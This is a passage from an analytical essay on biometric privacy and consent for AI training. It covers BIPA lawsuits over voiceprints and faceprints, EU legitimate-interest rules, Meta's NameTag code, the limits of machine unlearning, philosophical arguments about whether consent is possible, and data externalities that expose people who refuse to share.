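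Loevy & Loevy's *NVIDIA BIPA Complaint* (2026), written by the plaintiffs' law firm, alleges that the chipmaker Nvidia trained its voice models on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech from millions of people. It points out that Nvidia tells customers to clone only voices whose owners have consented, and alleges that Nvidia never asked for consent from the people whose speech it used. According to the complaint, the voiceprints are stored in the models' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so nobody can delete them on request. The plaintiffs therefore want the court to order Nvidia to destroy the models or retrain them without the data.

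The claim about parameters is probably overstated for most speakers, since a speech generator need not keep a separate record of each one. A more promising passage quotes Nvidia's documentation, which describes using speaker-verification software to compare voices during one stage of training. Such software computes voiceprints, so if Nvidia ran it on Marin's broadcasts, it made a voiceprint of her, even if the finished model did not retain one. The next question would be Nelson's, whether Nvidia could have identified her from that voiceprint, and a famous broadcaster's recordings usually come with her name attached.

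The plaintiffs first have to show that the companies used their recordings. The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit* (2026) reports that Apple's lawyers replied, "they allege only that their recordings are available on the internet". Apple is right that being online doesn't show a recording was used for training. But the companies have not published full lists of their training audio, and the plaintiffs had to plead mostly on "information and belief", according to MediaPost's *Voice Actors Sue Tech Companies Over AI Training*. People whom a company never asked for consent usually can't prove that it used their recordings, because the request is also how they would have learned of the use.

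In late July, Google and Meta asked judges to dismiss the suits against them. By 21 August the nine cases were before seven judges, and Apple had asked for a single judge to hear them all. Meta has since made the same argument about faces. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that, in a suit over training on Facebook and Instagram photos, the company says the plaintiffs cannot show that it used their photos. Meta also claims to be exempt from BIPA because it owns a financial services business.

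The complaint against Nvidia claims damages under five parts of BIPA, so the company could owe each person up to $25,000 if its violations were intentional. If 10,000 Illinois speakers won that much, Nvidia would pay $250 million, or roughly ten hours of its revenue, which is about $216 billion a year. An order to destroy or retrain its voice models would probably worry the company more.

### Two rulings on Messenger

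In 2026, two courts in California considered whether Meta had unlawfully taken voiceprints from people who sent voice messages. In both cases the plaintiff had a Facebook account, which makes it easy to ask for consent.

The first plaintiff, an Illinois user named Delgado, relied on BIPA. Meta answered that it held only recordings and had never used them to identify her. Judge Susan Illston refused to end the case in a May ruling that she unsealed in June, according to MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026). Following *Zellmer*, she held that "BIPA applies if it could", meaning if Meta could identify Delgado, even if it never did. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* adds that the evidence included Meta's means of linking recordings to accounts. Illston found the question of whether Meta had taken a voiceprint open enough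 to go to trial, but did not decide it.

In September a federal judge dismissed the other case because the plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his personal data when he signed up (Law360, *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*). The plaintiff, a Californian, had sued under an anti-hacking law (MediaPost, *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'*, 2026).

The rulings are consistent because the two laws require different kinds of consent. An anti-hacking claim generally fails if the user gave permission, and a broad clause in the terms of service can supply it. BIPA requires a release that states the specific purpose and length of storage, which a general clause about personal data is unlikely to do. Meta has also tried to use its terms to apply California law to Illinois users. In February 2026, a judge in southern Illinois refused to allow this in another Messenger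 case, holding that it would violate a fundamental policy of the state, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Messenger Biometric Privacy Suit Will Stay in Illinois* (2026). The Illinois standard is much closer to consent as philosophers describe it, since Simmons would not say that someone had consented if he had no idea what he was agreeing to.

### Training without consent in Europe

European companies have a more direct way to train on people's data without asking. In December 2024 the EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 in reply to questions from the Irish regulator, which supervises Meta and many other American companies. The opinion confirmed that a developer may rely on legitimate interest to train an AI model if it passes all three parts of the test. Under the opinion, regulators should consider what people could reasonably expect, based on factors such as whether they had posted the data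 publicly, what relationship they had with the developer, and whether they knew the data were online. A developer can improve its chances of passing by removing names, leaving out certain websites or giving people time to object before training starts.

The EDPB also said that a trained model is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data through queries. A regulator can order a developer to correct unlawful training and, in serious cases, to erase the model. These powers could lead to an order like the one the Chicago plaintiffs want, but only if a regulator chooses to use them.

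Meta announced that from 27 May 2025 it would train AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU, who could object through a form. A consumer organisation in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop it. On 23 May the court refused. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training and that no less intrusive method would work as well. It also found that people's interests did not outweigh Meta's, partly because Meta would remove identifiers such as names and email addresses and people could object or make their posts private.

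The ruling came in urgent proceedings, in which a court examines a case quickly, so it carries less weight than a judgment after a full trial. It is weakest on bystanders. The court recognised that public posts would contain sensitive facts about people other than the user. It held that the GDPR's ban on processing these people's sensitive data takes effect only when they ask for removal, an idea it borrowed from an earlier case about search engines. Someone who searches for her own name can find the page she wants removed, but Helen has no way to look up the class photo in Meta's training data, and she may not know that the father posted it.

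The European Commission wants to write this approach into the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed on 19 November 2025, would state that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest, while giving people an unconditional right to object. It would also let developers keep some sensitive data in training sets if they had tried to avoid collecting it and if removing it would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor replied in February 2026 that the clause on legitimate interest was unnecessary because the law already allowed such processing. They objected more strongly to a proposal to narrow the definition of personal data. The amendments cannot take effect until the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agree on a text.

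Supporters of the Omnibus can reasonably say that requiring consent would leave European developers with little besides paid datasets, at prices like those Sony AI paid. But a right to object helps only people who hear about the training, and those who appear in someone else's post are the least likely to hear about it.

### Whom the laws protected

Consent law has worked most clearly for Facebook's own users. The company paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a BIPA suit over Tag Suggestions, and about 1.6 million people in Illinois claimed at least $345 each. That November it shut down its face-recognition system worldwide and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and unclear regulation, not the lawsuit, but such a large settlement for one state's users must have influenced the decision. Meta later paid $68.5 million over Instagram,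 according to Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), and $1.4 billion to Texas.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Texas biometric law, yet the Texas payment, from a single case, was more than twice what Facebook's Illinois users got. A determined public enforcer can apparently achieve as much as a class action, provided the company has assets within reach. Private suits, however, do not depend on who holds office. Apple is still fighting one over face scans in its Photos app, and AppleInsider's *Apple Photos faceprint privacy lawsuit pared down a bit, will continue* (2026) puts the amount at stake at $32.5 billion.

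People with no account have received much less. Zellmer established that BIPA covers them but won nothing. European regulators ruled in favour of everyone in Clearview's database, but it grew about twentyfold between 2020 and 2025. The main practical gain was a ban on Clearview's sales to private companies, which the ACLU won through a BIPA suit. The ban protects people across the country and requires nothing from them.

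In these cases, companies that could not reach the people they recorded cut back instead of asking for consent. Facebook switched its system off, and Clearview gave up some of its customers. Where asking is impossible, a strict consent rule works as a ban. The trial judge in Zellmer's case made this point when he complained that Facebook would have to abandon Tag Suggestions everywhere. The legitimate interest rule instead lets the company go ahead unless somebody objects. For a bystander like Helen, the choice between those two rules decides what happens to her face without anyone finding out what she wants.

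## Could anyone give informed, free and revocable consent to these uses?

BIPA and the GDPR both assume that people can give valid consent when a company asks for it. Suppose a company does send Helen a form before it copies her face or voice, and she signs it. She has waived her claim only if she knew what she was agreeing to and could have refused. If medical research is the right model, she must also be able to withdraw her consent later.

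### What would Helen have to know?

In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2012), the legal scholar Daniel Solove made the best-known case against relying on consent. He argued that too many organisations collect data for anyone to deal with each of them separately, and that many harms appear only when someone combines data that different organisations gathered over years.

Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American who read the privacy policy of every website she visited would need about 201 hours a year. Even if Helen had the time, reading the policies would not be enough to make her consent informed. The forum could truthfully tell her that it publishes her posts, and the school could tell her that it puts staff photos on its website, but neither could warn her that a stranger would one day use the two together to find out who oxbow_lake is, because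 neither would know.

People's consent to the use of their data often means little, but the obvious remedy, having the state decide for them, leaves them even less choice. Solove calls this the consent dilemma.

Better forms have not solved the problem of informed consent. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) describes an experiment in which Omri Ben-Shahar's team found that simplifying privacy notices had essentially no effect on what people understood or were willing to disclose. In a Pew survey, 52% of people wrongly believed that a privacy policy guarantees confidentiality. Solove, who has studied privacy for more than twenty-five years, writes that he does not know enough to decide whether to use a smart doorbell.

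Patients rarely understand their operations either, yet hardly anyone concludes that they cannot consent to surgery. On Millum and Bromwich's account, a person has to understand what the other side will do, not everything that may follow from it. Solove thinks people must also be able to weigh the drawbacks against the benefits. The lower standard seems right for an act with clear limits, such as a school comparing Helen's face with her staff card at the door each morning. Surgery has safeguards that data collection mostly lacks. A surgeon owes duties to the patient and can lose her licence, so the patient does not have to investigate every risk.

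Consent cannot meet even the lower standard if the company cannot say what it will do with the data. Pistilli and Trevelin, who work at the AI model host Hugging Face, call this the scope problem in *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025). In their example, a voice actor records speech for a system that narrates audiobooks, but the trained model could also produce hate speech, political endorsements or financial advice in her voice. They conclude that generative AI makes informed consent impossible because nobody can foresee all the outputs.

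The example doesn't quite support that conclusion. If the actor agreed only to audiobooks, a company that uses her voice to endorse a candidate has broken the agreement. Someone who lends a friend her car can't foresee every journey either, but she can still lend it for the weekend and forbid him to race it. The actor likewise needs a limit that the company can keep. A company can keep one if it runs the voice model on its own computers and checks the scripts, but if it lets strangers download the model, it can't honestly offer her an audiobooks-only agreement.

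The scope problem is much more serious when someone is asked to let their data be used "to train AI", because no specific use is given. It is also serious for data that lasts. Someone who joined a forum in 2012 could reasonably assume that linking her posts to her real name would take a detective weeks. Lermen and colleagues' agent attempted such links for a few dollars each, which nobody writing a consent notice in 2012 could have told her.

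### Saying no to a pair of glasses

Whether a person can refuse depends mostly on what happens next. Someone who won't scan her face to unlock a phone can type a passcode. An employee who won't scan it for her employer may lose her job, and the Greek data protection authority fined the accountancy firm PwC over its handling of staff data partly because staff could not freely consent, according to a presentation by the law professor Nancy Kim, *What Does It Mean to Consent?*

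A person can refuse a street camera only by hiding their face. Lacking a good alternative doesn't by itself make consent unfree, because a patient whose only treatment is an unpleasant drug can still consent to take it. But the doctor did not cause the patient's illness, whereas the camera's operator took away Helen's option of walking to the bus without anyone recording or recognising her. The operator now treats her walk as acceptance. If this is an offer at all, it is clearly one that unfairly narrows her options.

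Bystanders don't get even that much. In June 2026 the magazine WIRED analysed the code of the Meta AI app, which people need for the main features of Meta's smart glasses, and found an unreleased face-recognition feature called NameTag. According to WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses*, people had downloaded the app more than 50 million times, and it had contained core parts of NameTag since January. In April, Meta had said it would take "a very thoughtful approach" before releasing any face recognition.

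NameTag used one AI model to find faces in the camera's view, another to crop them and a third to turn each into a faceprint. The app would check each faceprint against a database on the phone and alert the wearer to a match. The database was set up to receive updates from Meta. The app would crop and index unmatched faces and save them in a folder marked "pending".

Meta never switched the feature on. Two outside researchers reproduced key parts of WIRED's analysis, and a day after the report Meta released a version of the app with nearly all of the feature's code removed. Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, said the company could not answer questions about how the system would work because "the feature does not exist". WIRED had asked how long the app would keep faces it did not recognise and whether people could opt in or out, but Meta answered neither question.

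An opt-in would have protected strangers less than it sounds, because the app has to compute a faceprint of each passing face to check whether that person opted in. The rule would limit whom the app could name, but the app would still scan everyone. If it discarded unmatched faceprints immediately, as Facebook did with Zellmer's, Meta could argue that this was hardly more than seeing a face, which needs no consent. The "pending" folder ruled out that defence, because the app would have kept strangers' faces for later processing.

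In The Atlantic's *Who Owns Your Face?*, Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, asked whether a photographer who wanted to use face recognition should have to "chase someone down the street" with a form. He is right that this would be absurd, but it doesn't follow that the photographer may go ahead without consent. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious accident victim because the victim needs the operation, whereas Helen does not need a stranger's glasses to tell him her name.

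### Taking it back

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, though withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. For identification this is simple in principle. A biometric template is an entry in a database, and a company can delete it with one command. (Copies that it has already shared are another matter.)

A trained model contains no such entry. Each training example slightly changes many of the model's internal numbers, and later examples change the same numbers again, so none of them comes from Helen's data alone. Machine unlearning refers to methods for removing her data's influence anyway.

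The exact method is to delete her data and train the model again from the start. This is certain to work but costs as much as the original training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. Retraining it every month to honour that month's withdrawals would have cost over $1.2 billion a year. Voice and face models are usually far smaller, so their developers might be able to afford monthly retraining.

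In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published an exact method that takes less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). It divides the data into shards, trains a separate small model on each, and combines the models' answers by vote. If there are 20 shards and Helen's data is in one of them, the company retrains only that shard's model, on 5% of the data. Saving copies of each model during training reduces the work further, because retraining can start from the last copy made before the model reached her data.

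The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If 100 people withdraw and their data is spread at random, the expected number of shards that nobody's request touches is

20 × (19/20)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.12,

so the company will usually have to retrain everything. In the inventors' tests, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a set of shopping records, but only 1.36 times as fast on ImageNet, a large and difficult set of labelled pictures. Each small model also learns from less data, which tends to make it less accurate.

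Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead of retraining it. A common one runs training in reverse on the data to be forgotten, which makes the model worse at predicting that data, and continues normal training on other data to preserve the model's abilities. This takes little computation, but it doesn't guarantee that the information is gone.

Tests suggest that language models often keep much of the information they are supposed to forget. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues applied several unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's abilities. Afterwards the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. When the researchers then rounded the models' numbers, a routine step called quantization that makes a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. The methods had changed each number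 only slightly to avoid damaging the model, so rounding cancelled many of the changes. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts and recovered 88% of the original accuracy on other forgotten facts.

These experiments concerned facts and passages of text, not faces or voices. Even perfect unlearning may not achieve what a speaker wants, because systems such as VALL-E can imitate people they never trained on. A model retrained without Helen's recordings could still imitate her. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) describes a more relevant kind of unlearning, which trains a speech generator to speak in a random voice when someone gives it a recording of a protected speaker. The developer needs a recording of that speaker to set this up.

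Pistilli and Trevelin call all this the temporality problem and add that a model's outputs can spread and become training data for other models. They note that the French data protection authority recommends periodic retraining where it is not disproportionate, but doubt that open-source developers without commercial income could afford it.

But consent does not have to be completely reversible to be valid. A patient cannot take back an appendix operation, and a volunteer who leaves a drug trial ends her participation from then on but cannot have its published results recalled. A company could treat training similarly by removing Helen's data from its collection and leaving it out of the next model, provided it had told her beforehand that the current model would not change. If the company sells a clone of her voice, however, every new recording is a new use, and she should be able to stop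 this by having the company withdraw the voice from sale.

### Things nobody can consent to

In *A Consentability Framework*, Kim (2019) tries to explain which agreements, besides slavery contracts, the law should refuse to recognise. She calls an activity "consentable" if valid consent to it is possible, and also uses the word to mean that the activity is legal. She thinks the purpose of consent is to protect and promote autonomy, so she judges limits on consent by how they affect autonomy.

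On Kim's account, valid consent requires an outward sign of agreement, voluntariness and knowledge. Her main addition is a sliding scale, on which voluntariness and knowledge must be stronger the more an activity threatens a person's autonomy. She ranks harm to the body or mind as the most serious threat and restrictions on property as the least. If someone signs with too little knowledge or freedom for the size of the threat, Kim calls the consent defective. The agreement then loses its force, and a regulator or judge sets the terms. Even when consent is valid, the state should also ask whether the activity's social benefits outweigh its social harms.

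A faceprint is hard to place on this scale. Taking one hurts nobody, but it resembles a waiver of rights more than a loss of property, and it can last as long as the face does. Under Kim's approach, a ticked box would probably be enough for a phone that stores the faceprint only on the device, but a database that police in several countries can search would require much more.

Pistilli and Trevelin's third problem, the autonomy trap, also concerns consent that reduces later freedom. For example, a person agrees to share her financial history, and lenders use systems trained on such data to refuse her a loan. The harm is real, but an agreement can limit future choices and still be valid, as with a thirty-year mortgage. A slavery contract is different because it leaves almost no future choices. Most uses of a face or voice seem closer to the mortgage.

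Zacks (2020), in *Contract Consentability*, objects that forbidding a choice also reduces autonomy, and that Kim does not weigh this loss directly against the threat the choice poses. He imagines a car loan at more than 20% interest on which half the borrowers default and lose their cars, while the other half keep cars they could not otherwise have bought. He also points out that regulators who judge other people's consent have their own biases and moral preferences.

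### The case for inconsentability

Selinger and Hartzog (2019), in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, build on Kim's framework to argue that nobody can validly consent to face surveillance. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Consent to face surveillance is valid only if people can understand its risks.
2. The risks to an individual are too opaque for anyone to understand.
3. People also share interests in obscurity and in collective autonomy, which individual decisions do not serve.
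4. Permission for face surveillance conflicts irresolvably with those shared interests.

The first two premises imply that individual consent is invalid, and the last two imply that even valid consent would not be enough. Selinger and Hartzog also doubt that consent justifies milder uses, including verification.

The premise that people must understand the risks is too strong, because it would invalidate consent to a good deal of ordinary medicine. Kim's sliding scale, which requires people to understand more as the threat grows, is more plausible. Face surveillance is a large enough threat for this weaker premise to support the same conclusion.

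Whether the risks are too opaque for informed consent depends on the system. Nobody could tell Helen who will search Clearview's database in ten years, why, or what other data they will have by then. The risks are much easier to understand when a gym checks members' faces at its own door. The stored face template might leak, and a member cannot change her face as she would a password, but a competent adult can understand that quickly.

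Facebook's 2019 offer of face recognition is a harder case. After a $5 billion fine from the US Federal Trade Commission, the company had to explain the feature separately from its other policies and get users' express consent, and it left the feature off for new users unless they turned it on. Hartzog and Selinger, in *Why You Can’t Really Consent to Facebook’s Facial Recognition*, still thought the offer too tainted to accept, and wrote that it reflected "superficial views of autonomy and consent". This seems too harsh for a user who wanted her friends' photos tagged and understood that Facebook would keep a template to do it. The criticism is fair if she could not tell what else Facebook might later do with the template.

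The most original premise in the argument is that people share an interest in anonymity. Someone who walks through a crowd, attends a protest or visits a clinic relies on nobody there being able to name everyone else. Because the cameras scan everybody, one person cannot preserve that anonymity by refusing, and even a million people who agree cannot give it up on behalf of those who refuse. Kaplan (2023), in *To be a face in the crowd*, adds that face recognition turns anonymous video into data that someone can use to build detailed psychological profiles. The premise holds for cameras over streets and stations, but not for the gym, since a member who scans her face at the door does not make anyone outside easier to identify.

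Selinger and Hartzog's answer about the gym is that small uses prepare people for larger ones. In *Privacy Nicks*, Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024) argue that many minor losses of privacy leave a society "gradually conditioned to being watched", and point out that people now use their faces to unlock phones, board flights and pay for groceries. The evidence for this prediction is mixed. Tens of millions of people were unlocking phones with their faces when Facebook gave up its face recognition system in 2021 under public pressure, and the reaction to NameTag shows that people who accept the first use can still reject another. But Meta was building face recognition again within five years.

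The claim that the conflict is irresolvable goes too far. Legislatures often settle conflicts between what some people want and the interests everyone shares, such as through rules on smoking or noise. After a proper debate, a town might compromise by letting police search camera footage for a kidnapped child under a warrant. Selinger and Hartzog could reply that such exceptions grow, but that would again rely on the prediction about normalisation.

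### What willing people lose

Defenders of consent can point to cases where it plainly works. People with motor neurone disease often record their voices while they can still speak, so that software can later talk for them in something like their own voice. They know what the recordings are for and badly want the result. The people photographed for FHIBE agreed to a named use and can still withdraw. Refusing to recognise consent like this would be paternalist, and it would also harm people who want companies to have their data so that they are not "mis-seen", to use Xiang's term.

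Medical biobanks are a better test, because their participants agree to research that nobody has yet designed. Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank recruited about 500,000 people aged 40 to 69, who gave blood and other samples, let it follow their health records, and consented to health-related research in general. This broad consent seems valid because participants agreed to a purpose and to a way of making decisions. A committee vets the researchers who apply, the organisation is accountable for its decisions, and participants can withdraw at several levels, up to barring any further use of their data.

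Broad consent therefore solves part of the scope problem. A person doesn't need to foresee every use if she knows the kind of use and has good reason to trust whoever decides. But it can still go wrong, as in 2023, when *The Observer* reported that UK Biobank had shared data with insurance companies. Some participants believed it had promised not to do this, while UK Biobank maintained that the research was health-related and in the public interest. An AI company that asks to use voices "to improve our products" offers no comparable purpose or committee. It could copy the biobank's arrangements, but only for people it can contact.

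Solove would keep consent but weaken it. He would treat most consent to data use as "murky", so it would give a company only a limited licence and regulators could reject it. The company would have to ask for consent properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, act loyally towards them and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risks. People could still trade their data for a discount, but the rules would limit what a company gains from ill-informed consent.

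The charge of paternalism applies only to rules that protect people from their own choices. A state that stops Helen from joining a face-scanning gym overrides her judgement about her own life, but a state that stops a company from identifying everyone at a bus stop, when only half of them have agreed, protects the other half. The defence of consent therefore weakens the premise about shared obscurity less than the premise about opaque risks, which holds only for open-ended uses such as searchable databases and unrestricted training. Together, the two premises rule out consent as a justification for face surveillance in public places, but not for verification or for a voice clone with a named purpose and an owner who can withdraw it.

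## What can one person's refusal protect when other people's data reveal the same things?

Suppose Helen refuses every request for her data, and every company respects her refusal. Companies can still learn a good deal about her from people who agreed or never thought about it. This is a data externality, an effect of one person's data sharing on what others can infer about someone else. *Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2020) sorts these effects by whether the two people are linked by a social tie, a similarity or a difference.

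### Friends, relatives and the odd one out

Natalie Ram's 2022 Jotwell review of the article lists several kinds of tie. In a "passthrough", one person hands over information about another, or both use the same intermediary, so Helen's emails to Gmail users reach Google even if she objects to Gmail. In a "bycatch", a device aimed at one person also captures others, as a police body camera does. The father's post of the class photo is a passthrough, and the boy's video on the bus is bycatch.

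Software might reduce bystanders' exposure in photos. Hasan, Crandall and colleagues (2020), in *Automatically Detecting Bystanders in Photos to Reduce Privacy Risks*, worked on distinguishing a photo's subjects from bystanders, which a platform would have to do before it could blur the bystanders automatically. This could help Helen on the bus, but not with the class photo, because she is one of its subjects.

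People who share their DNA can also expose their relatives. *Genetic Privacy After Carpenter* recounts how investigators looking for the Golden State Killer, who murdered and raped people in California in the 1970s and 1980s, compared crime-scene DNA with profiles in GEDmatch, an online genealogy database. Joseph DeAngelo had not uploaded his DNA, but distant cousins had. Investigators used the partial matches to build family trees that led to him, and he pleaded guilty in 2020. Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated in 2018 that a database covering 2% of a population would contain a third cousin or closer relative of nearly everyone in it. Refusing to join would therefore protect very few of the other 98% from a search like this.

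A face reveals much less about family than DNA does. But if Helen's sister posts photos under her own name, a search for Helen's face with a loose match threshold might return the sister, whose page would probably lead to Helen.

People who share their data can also expose someone who refuses, by making her stand out. If 79 of the 80 staff at Helen's school let its cameras recognise them, the one face without a name is hers. Barocas and Levy call this a process of elimination. Refusing can also suggest what a person is withholding. If an insurer offers a discount to customers whose voice samples suggest that they don't smoke, most non-smokers will send one, and the insurer will suspect that the other customers smoke. Barocas and Levy call this adverse inference, and point out that a person who tries harder to hide may stand out even more.

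### Predicting what someone has withheld

In *Predictive privacy*, the philosopher Mühlhoff (2023) worries most about predictions, which don't require any connection between the people involved. A company first finds people for whom it has both easily available data, such as their Facebook "likes", and a sensitive fact, such as their sexual orientation. It trains a model to predict the fact from the available data, and can then apply the model to everyone else, including people who deliberately kept the fact to themselves.

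In a study published in 2018, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski used photos of faces to predict sexual orientation. They took 35,326 photos of 14,776 people from public profiles on an American dating site, where users had said whether they were looking for men or women. A face-recognition network turned each photo into a template, and a simple statistical model learned to predict a person's answer from the template. Given one photo each of a gay man and a heterosexual man, the program picked out the gay man 81% of the time. In the same test with women, it was right 71% of the time. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women. With five photos of each person, the program reached 91% for men and 83% for women.

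Picking the gay man from a pair is much easier than finding the few gay men in a crowd. When Wang and Kosinski mixed 70 gay men with 930 heterosexual men and gave the program five photos of each, 47 of the 100 men it ranked highest were gay. Picking at random would have found about seven, but the program was still wrong about more than half of its top hundred. Critics, including the psychologist Alexander Todorov, argued that it relied more on glasses, grooming and camera angle than on the shape of the face. If so, it would probably do worse on street footage, where people aren't posing for a dating profile.

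One person's refusal makes almost no difference to a model like this. Facebook had more than two billion users when Mühlhoff wrote. If 99.9% of them had kept their orientation off their profiles, two million would still have stated it, more than 130 times as many people as Wang and Kosinski used. Mühlhoff concludes that the most permissive minority decides what companies can predict about everyone. This is roughly right for traits that show up in the same way in people who share freely and people who don't, but it is a little too strong in general, because a model trained on the first group may be less accurate for the second.

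He says that a company violates someone's "predictive privacy" when it predicts personal information about her without her knowledge or against her will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. The prediction does not have to be true. An employer who rejects an applicant because software predicts that she has depression has wronged her even if she is well.

That definition covers many ordinary business practices. Insurers have long charged young drivers more because of other young drivers' accidents, and few careful young drivers agreed to this. Mühlhoff accepts that bank advisers and doctors made predictions about people long before AI. He thinks the important change is scale, because a company can apply a finished model to millions of people at almost no extra cost. He therefore adds a second definition, under which predictive privacy protects a whole community against the power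 of large data processors. This better explains why a platform should worry us more than a bank clerk's guess about a customer.

Companies can largely avoid the problem under the GDPR, because the regulation does not cover anonymous data and a model can learn from records without names. The Austrian regulator accepted in 2018 that a company can satisfy a deletion request by anonymising the person's record. The company can then go on training with that record. Mühlhoff argues that someone who clicks "yes" is deciding for many other people, so consent should count as a legal basis only where the consequences fall on the person who gives it. Taken literally, this would mean that consent rarely counts. The consent of the volunteers photographed for FHIBE, for example, would not be enough, because their images help developers to improve software that will scan other people. Mühlhoff would allow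 health research and some other useful work under a different legal basis, a list of approved purposes.

### The price of a half-known secret

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Too Much Data* why a market in data can fail to make companies pay people what their privacy is worth to them.

Here is a simplified case with invented numbers. A recruitment platform wants to know how likely Helen and her colleague Tom are to leave the school. Their answers are closely related because they work for the same head teacher. The platform's uncertainty about each of them is a variance of 1, and the correlation between the two is 0.8. If Tom shares his data, the platform's best guess about Helen improves, and the variance that remains is

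1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

The platform has already learned 64% of Helen's secret from Tom's data, so her refusal can protect only the other 36%. Suppose each of them values secrecy at *v* per unit of variance revealed. Helen would have wanted *v* for her data if Tom had not shared his. Now she should accept anything above 0.36*v*, since that is all she has left to lose by selling.

The platform values knowing each trait at 0.7*v*, so it gains 1.4*v* if it learns both, while Helen and Tom together lose 2*v*. The deal destroys value and should not happen, but the platform can still bring it about in two ways. It can offer them 0.36*v* each at the same time, and each will accept if they expect the other to. Or it can pay Tom the full *v* first and then offer Helen 0.36*v*.

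| | Offers at the same time | Offers in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to Tom | 0.36*v* | *v* |
| Paid to Helen | 0.36*v* | 0.36*v* |
| Platform's profit | 0.68*v* | 0.04*v* |
| Tom's loss after payment | 0.64*v* | 0 |
| Helen's loss after payment | 0.64*v* | 0.64*v* |

Whichever way the platform makes its offers, the three of them together are worse off by 0.6*v*. Helen loses 0.64*v* even if she turns the money down, because Tom's data have already revealed that much. With simultaneous offers, the platform pays less for both people's data (0.72*v*) than it would for one person's alone (*v*).

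Helen's price of 0.36*v* is low because of what others have already revealed. People often infer from users' willingness to give data away for almost nothing that they care little about privacy, but Acemoglu and colleagues warn against this inference. Competition doesn't reliably fix the problem. In their version with two platforms, it can make the outcome worse, partly because it can split users between platforms when they would get a better service together.

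These results depend on strong assumptions. Helen and Tom care only about their own secrets and the money, so Tom never refuses for her sake. The platform makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, and when several outcomes are possible, it gets the one it prefers. If Helen and Tom could agree to hold out, simultaneous offers of 0.36*v* would fail. Approaching them in turn, which is not in the paper, works in my example only because the platform values the data nearly as much as they do and Tom doesn't consider what the platform will do next. Acemoglu and colleagues also add random noise to each person's data. With their noise and a correlation of 0.8, the price falls from 0.5*v* to about 0.28*v* when the other person shares, a smaller drop than in my example. They show that the main results still hold if the platform doesn't know exactly how much people value privacy or how closely their data are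 related.

The result depends mostly on the correlation, and 0.8 is very high for two colleagues. At 0.1, Tom's data would reveal only 1% of Helen's secret, and she could still charge 0.99*v*. If a hundred colleagues shared their data, each with a correlation of 0.1 with Helen and with one another, they would together reveal about 9% of her secret, and no number of such colleagues could reveal more than 10%. The problem is therefore serious for close relatives and for traits that members of a group largely have in common, and much milder for traits that set Helen apart.

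Acemoglu and colleagues suggest a technical remedy called decorrelation, in which a trusted mediator collects everyone's data and passes on only a version that reveals nothing about the people who refused. Their claim that the platform would still learn as much about the people who share can't be right when only some people share. Only 36% of Tom's trait is unrelated to Helen's, so a platform that learned more than this about Tom would also learn something about Helen. The mediator would also need the data of the people who refused, to know what to remove.

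### Did Tom do anything wrong?

If Tom's sharing leaves Helen worse off, perhaps he should have asked her. Munch and Mainz discuss the strongest case for this view in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*. Peter takes a genetic test, learns that he is at risk of heart disease and posts the news online. His identical twin, Carl, had taken a similar test years before and told nobody, because he thought the information was not his alone to share. Peter replies that he may say what he likes about his own body.

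Munch and Mainz don't side with either twin, but they argue that even if Carl is right, hardly anyone else could make the same complaint. One of their reasons is that a right should impose duties on people only where they can, in principle, find out the facts that determine those duties. Peter knows that he has a twin and that twins share genes. Someone who posts a selfie has no way to know which strangers resemble her, or what a future model will learn from the resemblance. If she had a duty not to expose them, she would either violate it by accident or be afraid to post anything.

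This seems right about Tom and most people who share data. It doesn't excuse the platform, which knows whose traits it is trying to predict and could stop. Munch and Mainz reject only the claim that sharing facts about oneself violates other people's privacy. They leave open whether a company violates those people's privacy by drawing the inference.

### Who should decide, if not each person?

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, the legal scholar Viljoen (2021) argues that most privacy law misunderstands why companies collect data. She says they mostly want to know how people relate to one another, so that what they learn from one person applies to everyone who shares some feature with that person. She therefore treats data as a social relation, not as personal property or an extension of the self. On her view, collecting data can be wrong because it creates or worsens inequality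 between groups, even if it violates nobody's autonomy.

Two projects could use the same recordings and the same consent form. In one, a speech clinic trains software to understand people who stammer. In the other, a lender trains software to detect stress in callers' voices and charges anxious people more. We can't distinguish the projects by the volunteers' consent, because nearly all the benefit and harm falls on people who never signed. Viljoen concludes that choices about such projects are political decisions about whose interests should count, and that people should make them through democratic institutions. (Collective licensing, discussed later, is one possible institution of this kind.) She also criticises proposals to give people property rights in their data, and the example of Helen and Tom supports her, since Helen would own her data and still get only 0.36*v* for it.

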